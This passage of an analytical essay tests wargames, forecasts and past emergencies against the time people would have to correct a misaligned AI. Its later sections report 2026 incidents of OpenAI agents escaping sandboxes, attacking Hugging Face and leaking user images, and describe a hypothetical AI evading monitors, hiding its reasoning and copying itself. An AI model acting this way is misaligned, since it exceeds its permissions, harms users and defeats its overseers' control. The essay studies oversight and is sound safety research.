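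### The reply that a scenario stands for many paths

Scenario writers can reasonably reply to this arithmetic that a scenario only has to represent a family of similar paths, rather than predict the exact story. For example, if the executives never tell the government, a whistleblower might. Suppose that something else does the same job in half of the cases where a step fails. The chance of completing each of the five steps then rises from 80% to 90%, and the chance of reaching the ending rises from 33% to 59% (0.9⁵).

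The reply works well for a broad conclusion, such as that a company may find a fault while a rival is close behind. It also fits what Tversky and Kahneman say in favour of scenarios, that they can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. For example, if a story has a 3% chance of happening, its ending has at least a 3% chance.

But the reply doesn't support a specific number of weeks. If a whistleblower, rather than the executives, tells the government about the fault, it may find out in March instead of January. Paths that share an ending can take very different amounts of time, so the family might include windows of nine days and of two years. A writer who uses the reply should say which details the whole family has in common. The length of the window could be one of them only if there were a reason for it to be roughly the same on every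 path.

### Four versions of one nuclear crisis

Experiments on players can show which features of a crisis change people's decisions. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the same crisis with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Thailand. More than half the players had at least 15 years' professional experience.

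Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an invented nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear missiles. They told other teams that the neighbour could do this to them. Some teams had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and some had neither. Each team wrote a plan for a fairly mild crisis, then another for a full invasion.

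| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the mild crisis | Used nuclear weapons after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and a weakness of its own | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the game, the weakness made players more cautious, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Much of the earlier literature had predicted instead that a government afraid of losing control of its missiles would fire them early. The teams with the cyber weapon took more risks. Worryingly, some teams dealt with the weakness by letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch.

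These percentages come from small groups of roughly 29 teams each, so 21% is about six teams and 11% is about three. A split of six to none would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the cyber weapon probably mattered, but the difference between six and three could easily be due to chance.

To make the plans comparable, Schneider and colleagues left out the opponent and the adjudicator, and the second crisis unfolded the same way whatever a team had done in the first. This kept facilitators' opinions from affecting the results, but players never had to live with the consequences of their decisions, although the NATO handbook requires this of a wargame. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful, so that if it had no effect in the game, a weaker one in real life would probably have none either. That is a sensible way to test whether a factor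 matters at all, but it means that nobody should expect one government in five to use nuclear weapons in a real crisis of this kind.

### The same question in a game and in a survey

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) reports an experiment in which players faced opponents but had no discussion. In its online game, SIGNAL, three players compete for territory, resources and infrastructure on a map of hexagons over five rounds, and fixed rules determine all outcomes. Two of the three players have nuclear weapons. In 209 games they had only large ones, and in 216 they also had smaller, "tailored" ones, designed for instance to do less damage. Some strategists argue that such weapons make nuclear war more likely because using them seems more acceptable.

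In the game, the smaller weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the standard error is compatible with anything from a fall in the odds of about a third to a rise of more than half, so even 425 games could have missed a substantial effect.

Reddie and Goldblum then ran a survey that described similar situations and varied the weapons in the same way. This time the smaller weapons made escalation significantly more likely. Unlike the game's players, people answering a survey don't lose a city when the other side retaliates or have to find the resources for an attack, so the two methods may measure different things. Someone who had run only the survey would have reported a danger that didn't appear in the game, and there has been no real nuclear crisis with these weapons to show which method was closer to reality.

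The last round was also a problem, because players knew it was the last and could attack without fearing retaliation. The published model implies nuclear use in about 73% of the games without the smaller weapons. When the researchers discarded the last round, that fell to about 61%, and the estimated effect of the smaller weapons grew from 2% to 24%, though it still wasn't statistically significant. Organisers of AI games like Intelligence Rising, where teams decide at the very end whether to deploy the most advanced AI, could check for the same problem by not telling players which turn is the last.

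### Whether experts play differently

If experts and amateurs play alike, organisers can use cheaper players and run many more games. SIGNAL's players came from a university laboratory, an online marketplace for paid tasks and a sample of whoever was available. Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences in nuclear use between games with more and fewer players who had relevant education, knowledge or jobs. But players used large nuclear weapons more in games with more people from national security, and players who said they knew about nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to strike first. With this many comparisons, one or two such results could arise by chance.

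None of those players had advised a president. In 2018, the political scientist Reid Pauly studied people much closer to that role. He used declassified records of American Cold War games and found that elite players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. One well-known series, Sigma, ran from 1962 to 1967. Schneider said in an interview with the Hoover Institution that its two games in 1964 included some very influential players.

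The difference between Pauly's cautious officials and the 73% in SIGNAL doesn't show that officials are more careful than other people, because the two groups played different games. SIGNAL is set in an invented world and rewards the player with the highest relative score, while the Cold War games used recognisable countries and long discussions among colleagues. Organisers almost never repeated a Cold War game with the same scenario and starting conditions, so researchers can't use the records to separate the effect of the players from the effect of the game. They would need to give officials and students the same crisis under the same rules. An AI version could give both groups the September memo about Agent-4 and compare how quickly they stopped using it.

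The equipment used in a wargame may also affect how people play. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites work by Emery (2021) showing that computer assistance can lead to more rational play but also to more nuclear use.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

An experiment also depends on the organisers accepting results they don't like. In summer 2002, the US military tested new ideas about fighting a war in Millennium Challenge, a huge exercise that combined computer simulation with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general pictured in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023), commanded the opposing "Red" force.

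Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side couldn't intercept them, then attacked its fleet with missiles and swarms of small boats, sinking 16 ships in the simulation. The organisers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. They later restricted what his side could do, for instance by telling it to leave air defences where the Americans could destroy them. Van Riper gave up command in protest, and the Americans won.

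The organisers had a reasonable case for refloating the ships. Thousands of real troops were waiting to practise the later stages, and sending them home after the first attack would have wasted most of the exercise. Everyone could still have learned from the sinking. But the organisers also limited Red's moves to keep the exercise on course, so the American victory was not evidence that the new ideas worked.

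Organisers of an AI game face the same temptation. Suppose the player acting as a misaligned AI escapes from the company in the first half-hour, and ten people have set aside the whole afternoon. The facilitator may rule that the escape failed so that everyone gets to play. If the players then stop the AI in the scenario's third month, the record will make it look as if they had at least three months, although they had almost no time before the original escape. The facilitator could avoid this by recording the escape as the outcome and treating the rest of the afternoon as a second game.

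### Language models as players

Language models make experiments much faster to run. A small group of people needs 20 minutes or more for a full game of the AI incident exercise HAIWIRE, while Hogan and Brennen could simulate one in under a minute on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, one machine could run 10,000 games in a week. It could also rerun the same crisis with one sentence changed, without the earlier game affecting how the simulated players respond.

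In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The result most relevant to AI exercises is that models fared differently in scenarios with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models in scenarios without a deadline. It won six out of eight in scenarios with one, because it escalated sharply when it was about to run out of time. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two out of six with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came as part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may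 have contributed. The samples are also tiny. Even if deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, a split this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

Still, a deadline could plausibly matter in games about correcting AI. RAND's human players also favoured more aggressive measures when they thought time was short. If a language model plays the misaligned AI, telling it that people will shut it down in three weeks may make it act sooner. The designer's choice of deadline would then affect when the game reached the point of no return.

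Each of Payne's three models used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64% and 86% of its games, and none ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute such escalation to models' training text, which contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest a different cause. They expected AI players to escalate a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, but the players kept finding ways out, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed. They ran each version only a few times, and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their game also let players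 write their own moves, while Payne's had them choose from a list. A larger experiment could separately vary the objective, the use of a list and the model.

A model can also look cautious because of its instructions. In the wargame where NSI had an AI play Russia against 15 NATO officers, the AI never made a direct nuclear threat. NSI's report gives the prompt's penalty for escalation as one likely reason. Specialists on Russia thought the real leadership would be more volatile.

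Small changes in wording can have large effects on a model's answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a nuclear crisis game for nine models that changes only the language of play. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A company that used a model to rehearse its response to a dangerous AI would need to check how far the model's advice depended on such details.

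### Better players and more runs

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared how more than 100 national security experts and several language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The overall pattern of responses was similar, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. When a model wrote out a discussion among team members, the members agreed with one another to an extent the paper calls "farcical harmony". That would be a serious defect in a game about correction, because people spend much of the response time disagreeing. A simulated board that never argues will decide too quickly, whether it chooses to stop a misaligned AI or keep it running.

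Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) review 100 studies of AI in wargames and argue that models are approaching human experts at strategic planning and will one day surpass them. They call for more research on safety and on explaining models' decisions, since military organisations already use language models in open-ended games.

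A strong model playing the misaligned AI might find the hidden back door that nobody in the AI Futures games tried. But a model that always finds the best move could be a poor stand-in for real executives, who get tired, worry about lawsuits and misread memos. Measuring how much the model's play differs from theirs would require watching real executives in a comparable crisis.

Extra runs don't solve this. If a game gives wrong answers on average, the expected squared error of an estimate from n independent runs is

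bias² + σ²/n,

where the bias is the gap between the game's long-run average and the truth, and σ is the standard deviation from one run to the next. Say the real window would be ten weeks, the game's windows average six, and σ is four weeks. With four runs, the typical error is about 4.5 weeks. With 10,000 runs it is 4.0 weeks. The second term has almost disappeared and the first hasn't changed. To reduce the bias, someone would have to know about the ten weeks, and if they knew that they wouldn't need the game.

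### Changing only the referee

An experiment from October 2026 shows how much can depend on the adjudicator alone. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) took 378 moves from nine games about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One question in the games is what counts as proof of the agents' intentions, which would help decide when a correction window opens. In each game, the players state the odds of a move succeeding, and an adjudicator sets the number they need to roll on a 20-sided die for it to succeed.

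Epstein kept the moves and dice rolls the same and changed only how the target numbers were set. In one version, a rulebook set them. In the others, an AI judge could adjust the rulebook's number, an AI judge chose the number freely, or four AI judges voted on it. When the same judge ruled on the same moves a second time, 3% to 6% of the outcomes changed if it started from the rulebook's number, and 14% to 16% changed if it chose freely.

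Overall success rates can hide reversed rulings. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, 24 in one direction and 16 in the other, so the number of successful moves changed by only 8. Reversals matter more when a conclusion depends on a few moves. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings. If each had an independent 15% chance of changing on a second run, the chance of at least one changing would be 91%. In the actual experiment, every re-run changed how often that finding appeared.

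For an AI game, this favours fixed rules or a rulebook that the adjudicator can adjust, at least when organisers want to compare groups. But Epstein measured how much rulings varied and had no correct answers to check them against, so a rulebook that always gives an AI a 30% chance of escaping could be consistently wrong.

### What carries over from a game to a real crisis

The experiments on nuclear crises give an idea of how far absolute numbers from a game can be trusted.

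| Game | How often someone used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, mild crisis | 0% of teams |
| Schneider and colleagues, after the invasion | 9% of teams |
| Reddie and Goldblum, without the smaller weapons | about 73% of games |
| Payne, tactical weapons | 64% to 86% of each model's games |

These rows count different things, and the crises differ in severity, so the results need not agree. But someone who wanted to know how likely nuclear war is in a real crisis could find support in them for almost any answer. An AI game's estimate of how many weeks people would have to correct a fault has no better basis.

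Comparisons within one game are more useful, because both versions share the same map, rules and type of player. In a hypothetical experiment, committees with an agreed threshold for stopping a suspect model take three turns to decide, and committees without one take five. The threshold shortens the decision by two weeks if a turn represents a week, or by two months if it represents a month, but the reduction is 40% whatever length the designer chose. If a company's own records show that it takes ten days to stop a model, a figure the game can't supply, it could hope to do it in about six with a threshold.

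The 40% might not carry over either. If the company spends most of its ten days waiting for test results, a threshold that shortens the argument will save much less. Changes in probability also depend on the starting point. Doubling the odds of an outcome raises its probability from 9% to about 17%, or from 73% to about 84%, so a planner who knows only that the odds double can't say how many extra failures to expect.

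All of this evidence concerns response time. Even when researchers assign players at random, the briefing, the rules or the adjudicator still determines how much time is available to correct a mistake. Better figures for the time available have to come from tests of real AI systems and from their failures.

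## Checks against events: scored forecasts, past emergencies and AI incidents

Nobody has yet had to correct a misaligned superhuman AI, so there is no real correction window to compare with the weeks described in a scenario. Some parts of the exercises can be checked against real events. *AI 2027* made dated predictions, and many of the dates have passed. Governments rehearsed a flood and two pandemics shortly before real ones struck. In 2026, OpenAI twice paused training after its AI agents broke out of their test environments, and those incidents give actual times for some stages of a correction.

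### How AI 2027's early predictions turned out

*AI 2027* forecast AI performance on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an AI can fix real software bugs, and OSWorld, which tests whether it can do basic computer tasks. It also forecast how the leading company's business would grow and how close its competitors would be.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
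| 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025 | about 42%, rising to 66% in November 2025 |
| 80% on OSWorld in early 2026 | about 73% in February 2026 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Competitors 3 to 9 months behind in late 2025 | top American companies 0 to 2 months apart |

The OSWorld results are from Anthropic's launch announcements for its Claude models and use a corrected version of the benchmark, so that comparison is slightly inexact. The other outcomes are from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), its February 2026 assessment of its own scenario.

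They expressed most of the results as a pace of progress, where 1 means that progress is as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. For example, the scenario came out at the beginning of April 2025 and expected a score of 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, which is four months later if we take it to mean the end of July. A model reached that score in late November, after nearly eight months, so the pace was about 0.5.

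AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress on the quantitative predictions was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. That number depends on how the predictions are grouped. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The graders therefore averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. This seems reasonable, since computing power matters here mainly for the capabilities it produces, and it also lowers the scenario's score.

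The grade for time horizons on coding tasks depends on which curve is used for comparison, because the graph shared with the original forecast was drawn incorrectly. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecast's model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph.

The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and that personal assistants would struggle to find users. This is weaker support than it sounds. They admit that their description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. They also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users prompted them. They called the "MechaHitler" episode of 2025 only a potential counterexample, because users had provoked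 some of the behaviour, but an outside grader might have been stricter.

The scenario's optimism about SWE-bench Verified was fairly common among people who follow AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents, according to AI Futures Project, expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half, and the scenario's revenue forecast was better than theirs.

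Daniel Kokotajlo also wrote an earlier forecast, a 2021 scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that a reader who didn't notice its date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. Two decent results are better evidence of skill than one, though people pay attention to the 2021 scenario partly because it turned out well.

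The last entry in the table is probably the most important for the correction window. In the scenario, the main argument against stopping Agent-4 is that a competitor is close behind, and real American companies turned out to be closer together than in the scenario. One reader of the grading doubted that any company could still be called the leader, since each was ahead in different areas. If that is right, executives may have trouble saying how much of a lead they would give up by pausing.

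### Measurements of the research speed multiplier

The multiplier of 50 that leaves people about eight weeks to stop Agent-4 applies only to algorithmic progress. About half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, so *AI 2027* treats a fourfold speedup in algorithmic progress as roughly a doubling of overall progress. A measurement of how quickly people write code covers only some of the work that goes into better algorithms, and none of the progress that comes from more computing power.

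The scenario had the multiplier reaching 1.9 by the end of 2026. When AI Futures Project graded the scenario, it found this forecast behind pace, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of where the multiplier started. A randomised trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic's technical staff later gave a median estimate of a twofold speedup in coding, which would speed up research by much less because researchers also wait for experiments to run. A commenter on the AI Futures Project (2026) blog called the grade arguably too harsh. Uplift grew during 2025, but from a lower base than AI Futures Project had thought, so by the end of the year it was about where the project had thought it was at the start.

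In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

These percentages can't be read as a multiplier, but simple arithmetic shows how they might be related. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes faster by a factor of

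1 / (1 − f).

If the 46% applied to all research work, the multiplier would be about 1.9, which is also what *AI 2027* expected for the end of 2026. That assumption is generous, because the 46% describes only tasks of a certain length that people chose to give to agents, and someone still has to check the results. A multiplier of 50 would require f to be 98%, leaving only one-fiftieth of the original work to people and slow experiments. The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same kind of work. They might switch to projects that suit agents, which would raise the multiplier, or the agents might all compete for the same computers, which would lower it.

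METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models can complete half of the new, harder tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The central *AI 2027* trajectory has the horizon reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026, at 80% reliability instead of 50%. Going from 27 hours to 120 takes a little over two doublings, or nearly eight months at the current rate. The gap is probably larger than that because 80% reliability is harder to achieve. However, the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and companies' unreleased models may be further along.

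The evidence suggests that AI is now speeding up research meaningfully and that the effect is growing fast, but nobody has measured a speedup close to 50.

### Why a good start supports the ending only weakly

A correct prediction supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories predicted something else. In April 2025, many people who expected slow progress after 2027 would also have predicted that agents would improve, remain unreliable and bring in a lot of money.

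Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to a takeoff of a year or less. Suppose also that the scenario had a 60% chance of doing this well on its 2025 predictions if such a takeoff is coming, and a 50% chance otherwise. The reader's new estimate should be

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 23%.

These numbers are invented, but the small change is typical of cases where both theories predicted nearly the same thing. A result that only one of them predicted, such as a measured multiplier of 10 by late 2026, would have changed the reader's view much more.

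The early and late parts of the story also depend on different causes. During 2025, people did most of the research and companies bought more chips. In the scenario's autumn of 2027, AI does most of the research. No benchmark score from 2025 could have tested how fast that research would go, whether Agent-4 would be misaligned, whether anyone would catch it, or how a committee would vote.

AI Futures Project extrapolates from the 65% with some care. At that pace, the takeoff that *AI 2027* fits into 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, the estimate becomes mid-2028 to mid-2030. There is no particular reason to adjust the eight-week correction window in the same way, because the 65% was measured mostly on benchmarks and company finances, not on the time one AI needs to build another. Dividing eight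 weeks by 0.65 would give just over 12 weeks, but the true adjustment could go in either direction.

### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

Emergency planners, unlike AI researchers, have a few cases where the disaster they had rehearsed happened soon afterwards. In July 2004, officials from about 50 organisations met in Baton Rouge to plan for Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that floods New Orleans. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city.

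Pam got much of the physical damage right. Its scenario put large parts of New Orleans under 10 to 20 feet of water and displaced more than a million people, and Katrina did roughly the same. The head of the company that designed the exercise emphasized these similarities to a Senate committee in 2006. She had an interest in doing so, but the similarities are real. They came mostly from computer models of storm surge, which scientists could check against earlier hurricanes. The officials in Baton Rouge contributed little to this accuracy.

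Pam's designers expected more than 60,000 deaths, far above the counts for Katrina, which range from about 1,400 to 1,800. One reason is that human behaviour was harder to model than flooding. The designers assumed that only about a third of the population would leave before the storm, but more than 80% did.

Pam was also wrong about how the city would flood. In the exercise, water pours over levees that stay standing, but in Katrina several floodwalls along the drainage canals collapsed before the water reached their tops. A planner who used Pam to estimate how quickly each neighbourhood would fill would have relied on the wrong mechanism.

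Katrina provides an actual measurement of a correction window and of how much of it passed before a decision. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House committee's report on the disaster, concluded that officials had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall, but that New Orleans did not receive a mandatory evacuation order until 19 hours before. So 37 of the 56 hours, about two-thirds, passed before the order. Residents had less than the remaining 19 hours to leave safely, because strong winds make roads dangerous well before a hurricane's centre arrives.

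Pam did not predict either figure. The length of the warning depended on the storm's path and the forecasters' skill. The exercise concentrated on search and rescue, shelter, medical care and debris after landfall. It could not have revealed that a mayor would hesitate over an evacuation order, because nobody at the exercise in Baton Rouge had to issue one.

### Exercise Cygnus, Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

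Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic, gave a very specific warning of a problem that arose during the COVID-19 pandemic. About 950 people took part in the exercise in October 2016. Public Health England concluded in its report that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe influenza pandemic. It also doubted that care homes and home carers could cope if hospitals discharged patients early to free up beds. In the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes within a month, many without a test for COVID-19, and the homes suffered terribly.

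Crimson Contagion, an exercise that the US Department of Health and Human Services ran between January and August 2019, simulated the spread of an influenza virus from China. Its draft report, which the New York Times published in March 2020, described three problems that happened again during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020: agencies were unsure who was in charge, states closed schools on different schedules, and the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment.

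The exercise also projected 586,000 American deaths. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans in about three years, so the projection was the right order of magnitude, but largely by luck. The designers had chosen a different virus with its own rate of spread, and a milder or deadlier virus would have given a different total with the same players.

Both exercises missed things that later mattered a great deal. They rehearsed influenza, for which laboratories already had tests and manufacturers knew how to make vaccines. The United States lost about three weeks in February 2020 because the first test kits from its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty. British planners had not seriously prepared for a national lockdown, and the country's official inquiry found in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Alice, a much smaller British exercise in 2016,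 had dealt with a coronavirus, and its participants asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. But Cygnus had far more influence on national planning.

Neither of the large exercises tested the early weeks, when containment might still have been possible. Cygnus opened in the seventh week of its pandemic, and the main part of Crimson Contagion also began weeks after the first American case. Britain announced its first Covid-19 cases on 31 January 2020 and locked down on 23 March, 52 days later, or just over seven weeks. Because the designers of Cygnus started it in week seven, its players would have missed nearly all of that period.

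In all three cases, the exercises were good at finding existing weaknesses. Care homes were already short of staff and the United States was already short of masks, and a few days of discussion among the people who ran these services was enough to reveal the shortages. The exercises were poor guides to how a particular disaster would unfold, and they did not estimate how long people would have. RAND's AI games have the same strength and weakness.

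There is also a selection problem, because people remember Pam and Crimson Contagion for the disasters that followed. In 2011 the United States held a national exercise about a huge earthquake in the middle of the country, and no such earthquake has happened. An exercise with 20 findings will also contain several that match almost any later emergency, since unclear responsibilities and poor communication are common in emergencies. A fair test would have someone score all the findings of all such exercises without knowing which disasters followed.

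### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

AI companies have now had emergencies of their own. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped the sandbox in which the company was testing them, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face. The agents were looking for the hidden answers to a benchmark. In September, an agent working on an information-search task found it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access.

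| Stage | July incident | September incident |
|---|---|---|
| Signs reach people | Hugging Face reports an attack on 16 July; OpenAI finds its own agents responsible on 20 July | alert within 15 minutes; a person acknowledges it 3 minutes later |
| The agents stop | OpenAI moves to shut them down on discovery | about 2.5 hours later, by hand, after the automatic shutdown fails |
| Wider pause | two weeks from late July | 20 September to 1 October |
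| Restart | case by case; largest planned run still on hold on 18 August | that model does not resume; OpenAI plans a new run with better alignment |

In the July incident, the slowest step was discovering what had happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* notes that the victim reported the attack several days before OpenAI seems to have realised that its own AI was involved. OpenAI had been monitoring its most important training runs and internal deployments, which it considered the highest risk, but not every run where a model could use tools. Other cases took much longer to become known. In June, an agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the authorities learned of it only in September.

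By September, the monitoring detected problems in minutes rather than days, and most of the delay was in responding to the alert. A person knew about the alert within about 18 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. People may have spent some of that time working out what the alert meant, and some of it assuming that the automatic shutdown had worked.

OpenAI now needs 35 seconds for a technical stop, counted from the decision to intervene. If the teams had used all 30 minutes that the August rule allows for checking an alert, and then made a 35-second stop, the run would have ended about 49 minutes after it began to misbehave. The technical stop would account for around 1% of that time. Making it twice as fast would save less than 20 seconds, while giving the teams 15 minutes instead of 30 to check the alert would save 15 minutes but lead to more false alarms.

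The central stopping system does address what went wrong in September, but in another way. OpenAI says it built the system to keep working when others fail, and to stop model output if the system itself goes down. Only drills and further incidents can establish whether it does so in a real emergency. Tabletop exercises rarely include a stop button that doesn't work, but designers could easily add one.

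Restarting took the longest. After the July incident, OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then went through the remaining work piece by piece. Four weeks after the discovery, a significant number of jobs were still on hold. The "two-week pause" covered only reinforcement learning on models intended for release.

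The length of the pause also understates the time needed for a repair that worked. OpenAI announced its improved safeguards on 18 August, and the September agent got out 33 days later through a gap in the network restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after which the most advanced training resumed without live internet access. Sealing the sandbox, which is ordinary security engineering, took two attempts and 73 days, counted from the discovery in July to the end of the second pause. *AI 2027* allows about three months for a much harder repair, in which staff have to change the AI's goals.

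EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since changed its view and concluded that sandboxes cannot contain highly capable models on their own. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. In August, it estimated that this kind of monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so a company in a close race might be tempted to cut back on it.

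### How far an AI that resists would differ

None of these agents is known to have fought the people who stopped it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for the July agents if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant the model had developed malicious goals of its own. Some circumstances also made the attack less surprising. Astral Codex Ten points out that the AI was taking a cybersecurity test, that OpenAI had switched off some of its usual guardrails for the test, and that the company may have set up the test environment badly. The September agent, by contrast, was trying to answer a question.

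Agent-4 would behave differently at every stage. It would try to avoid the signs that the monitors look for. OpenAI's monitors examine, among other things, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives, according to Fortune. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to give models as little reason as possible to hide their intentions. If that training failed, the 15 minutes in September could not be used to estimate how long detection would take.

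An AI like Agent-4 would also try to influence the decision. In September, OpenAI's agent was plainly connected to something it should not have reached, so there was little to dispute. The evidence against Agent-4 is ambiguous, so Agent-4 could dispute it. It might also have copied itself elsewhere before the company tried to stop it, in which case a 35-second shutdown would stop only the copies the company controls.

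It is reasonable to treat the times from 2026 as close to a minimum for a company with similar procedures. People needed two and a half hours to stop an agent that wasn't resisting and more than ten weeks to complete a repair that it wasn't sabotaging, so they would probably need longer if an agent resisted and sabotaged the repair. But companies learn from incidents. OpenAI's detection improved from days to minutes in two months, and a more frightening case might lead companies to act faster.

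The incidents provide much less information about the time available. OpenAI could still switch off both sets of agents when it found them, but nobody knows how much longer it could have done so. Some of the damage, however, could no longer be undone by the time OpenAI discovered it. Kahn reports that agents in some of the incidents had posted private images from ChatGPT users on the internet. Stopping the agents could prevent further leaks, but nobody could be sure of retrieving every copy of those images.

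## Finding the deciding questions and preparing decision-makers

People can use a scenario exercise to find out which questions a decision depends on and to practise making that decision, even if every date in the scenario is wrong.

### From an argument in a game to a question worth studying

A disputed question is a crux if its answer would change the decision. Games are good at exposing cruxes because players have to commit to specific decisions. Two people at a conference can agree that a company should stop a dangerous model without noticing that they disagree about what counts as dangerous. They will probably notice within an hour if they play the safety lead and the chief executive in a game about Agent-4.

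If players disagree about whether to stop the model, the facilitator could ask each of them what they would have to learn to change sides, rather than letting them vote and move on. Suppose the chief executive would stop the model if alarms like those in the game were usually right, and the safety lead would keep it running if the same alarms often went off for healthy models. Their dispute then depends on how often the alarms are false. Somebody can investigate that after the game, whether or not anything like Agent-4 ever exists.

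"Would the evidence justify a halt?" splits into how often monitors catch real misbehaviour (the hit rate), how often they raise false alarms, and how sure leaders need to be before they stop. Let p be the chance that the model is misaligned before anyone hears an alarm, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. After an alarm, the chance that the model is misaligned is

p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f].

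Suppose both players put p at 10% and h at 80% but disagree about the false-alarm rate, f. The safety lead thinks f is 5% and gets 64%, while the chief executive thinks it is 40% and gets 18%. If both would stop the model at 50% or higher, they disagree about whether to halt it now, and measuring f could settle the disagreement. If both would stop it at 10% or higher, they would both stop it now, and their disagreement about f would not affect the decision.

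The threshold for halting can also depend on the correction window. A leader who weighs only expected losses should halt when the chance of misalignment exceeds C / L, where C is the loss caused by a halt and L is the loss the halt would prevent if the model is misaligned. If L is ten times C, the threshold is 10%. But if the halt has only an even chance of coming in time, it prevents half as much on average, and the threshold rises to 20%. Leaders who suspect they are already too late may therefore ask for more evidence and use up more time getting it.

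### Measuring the parts outside the game

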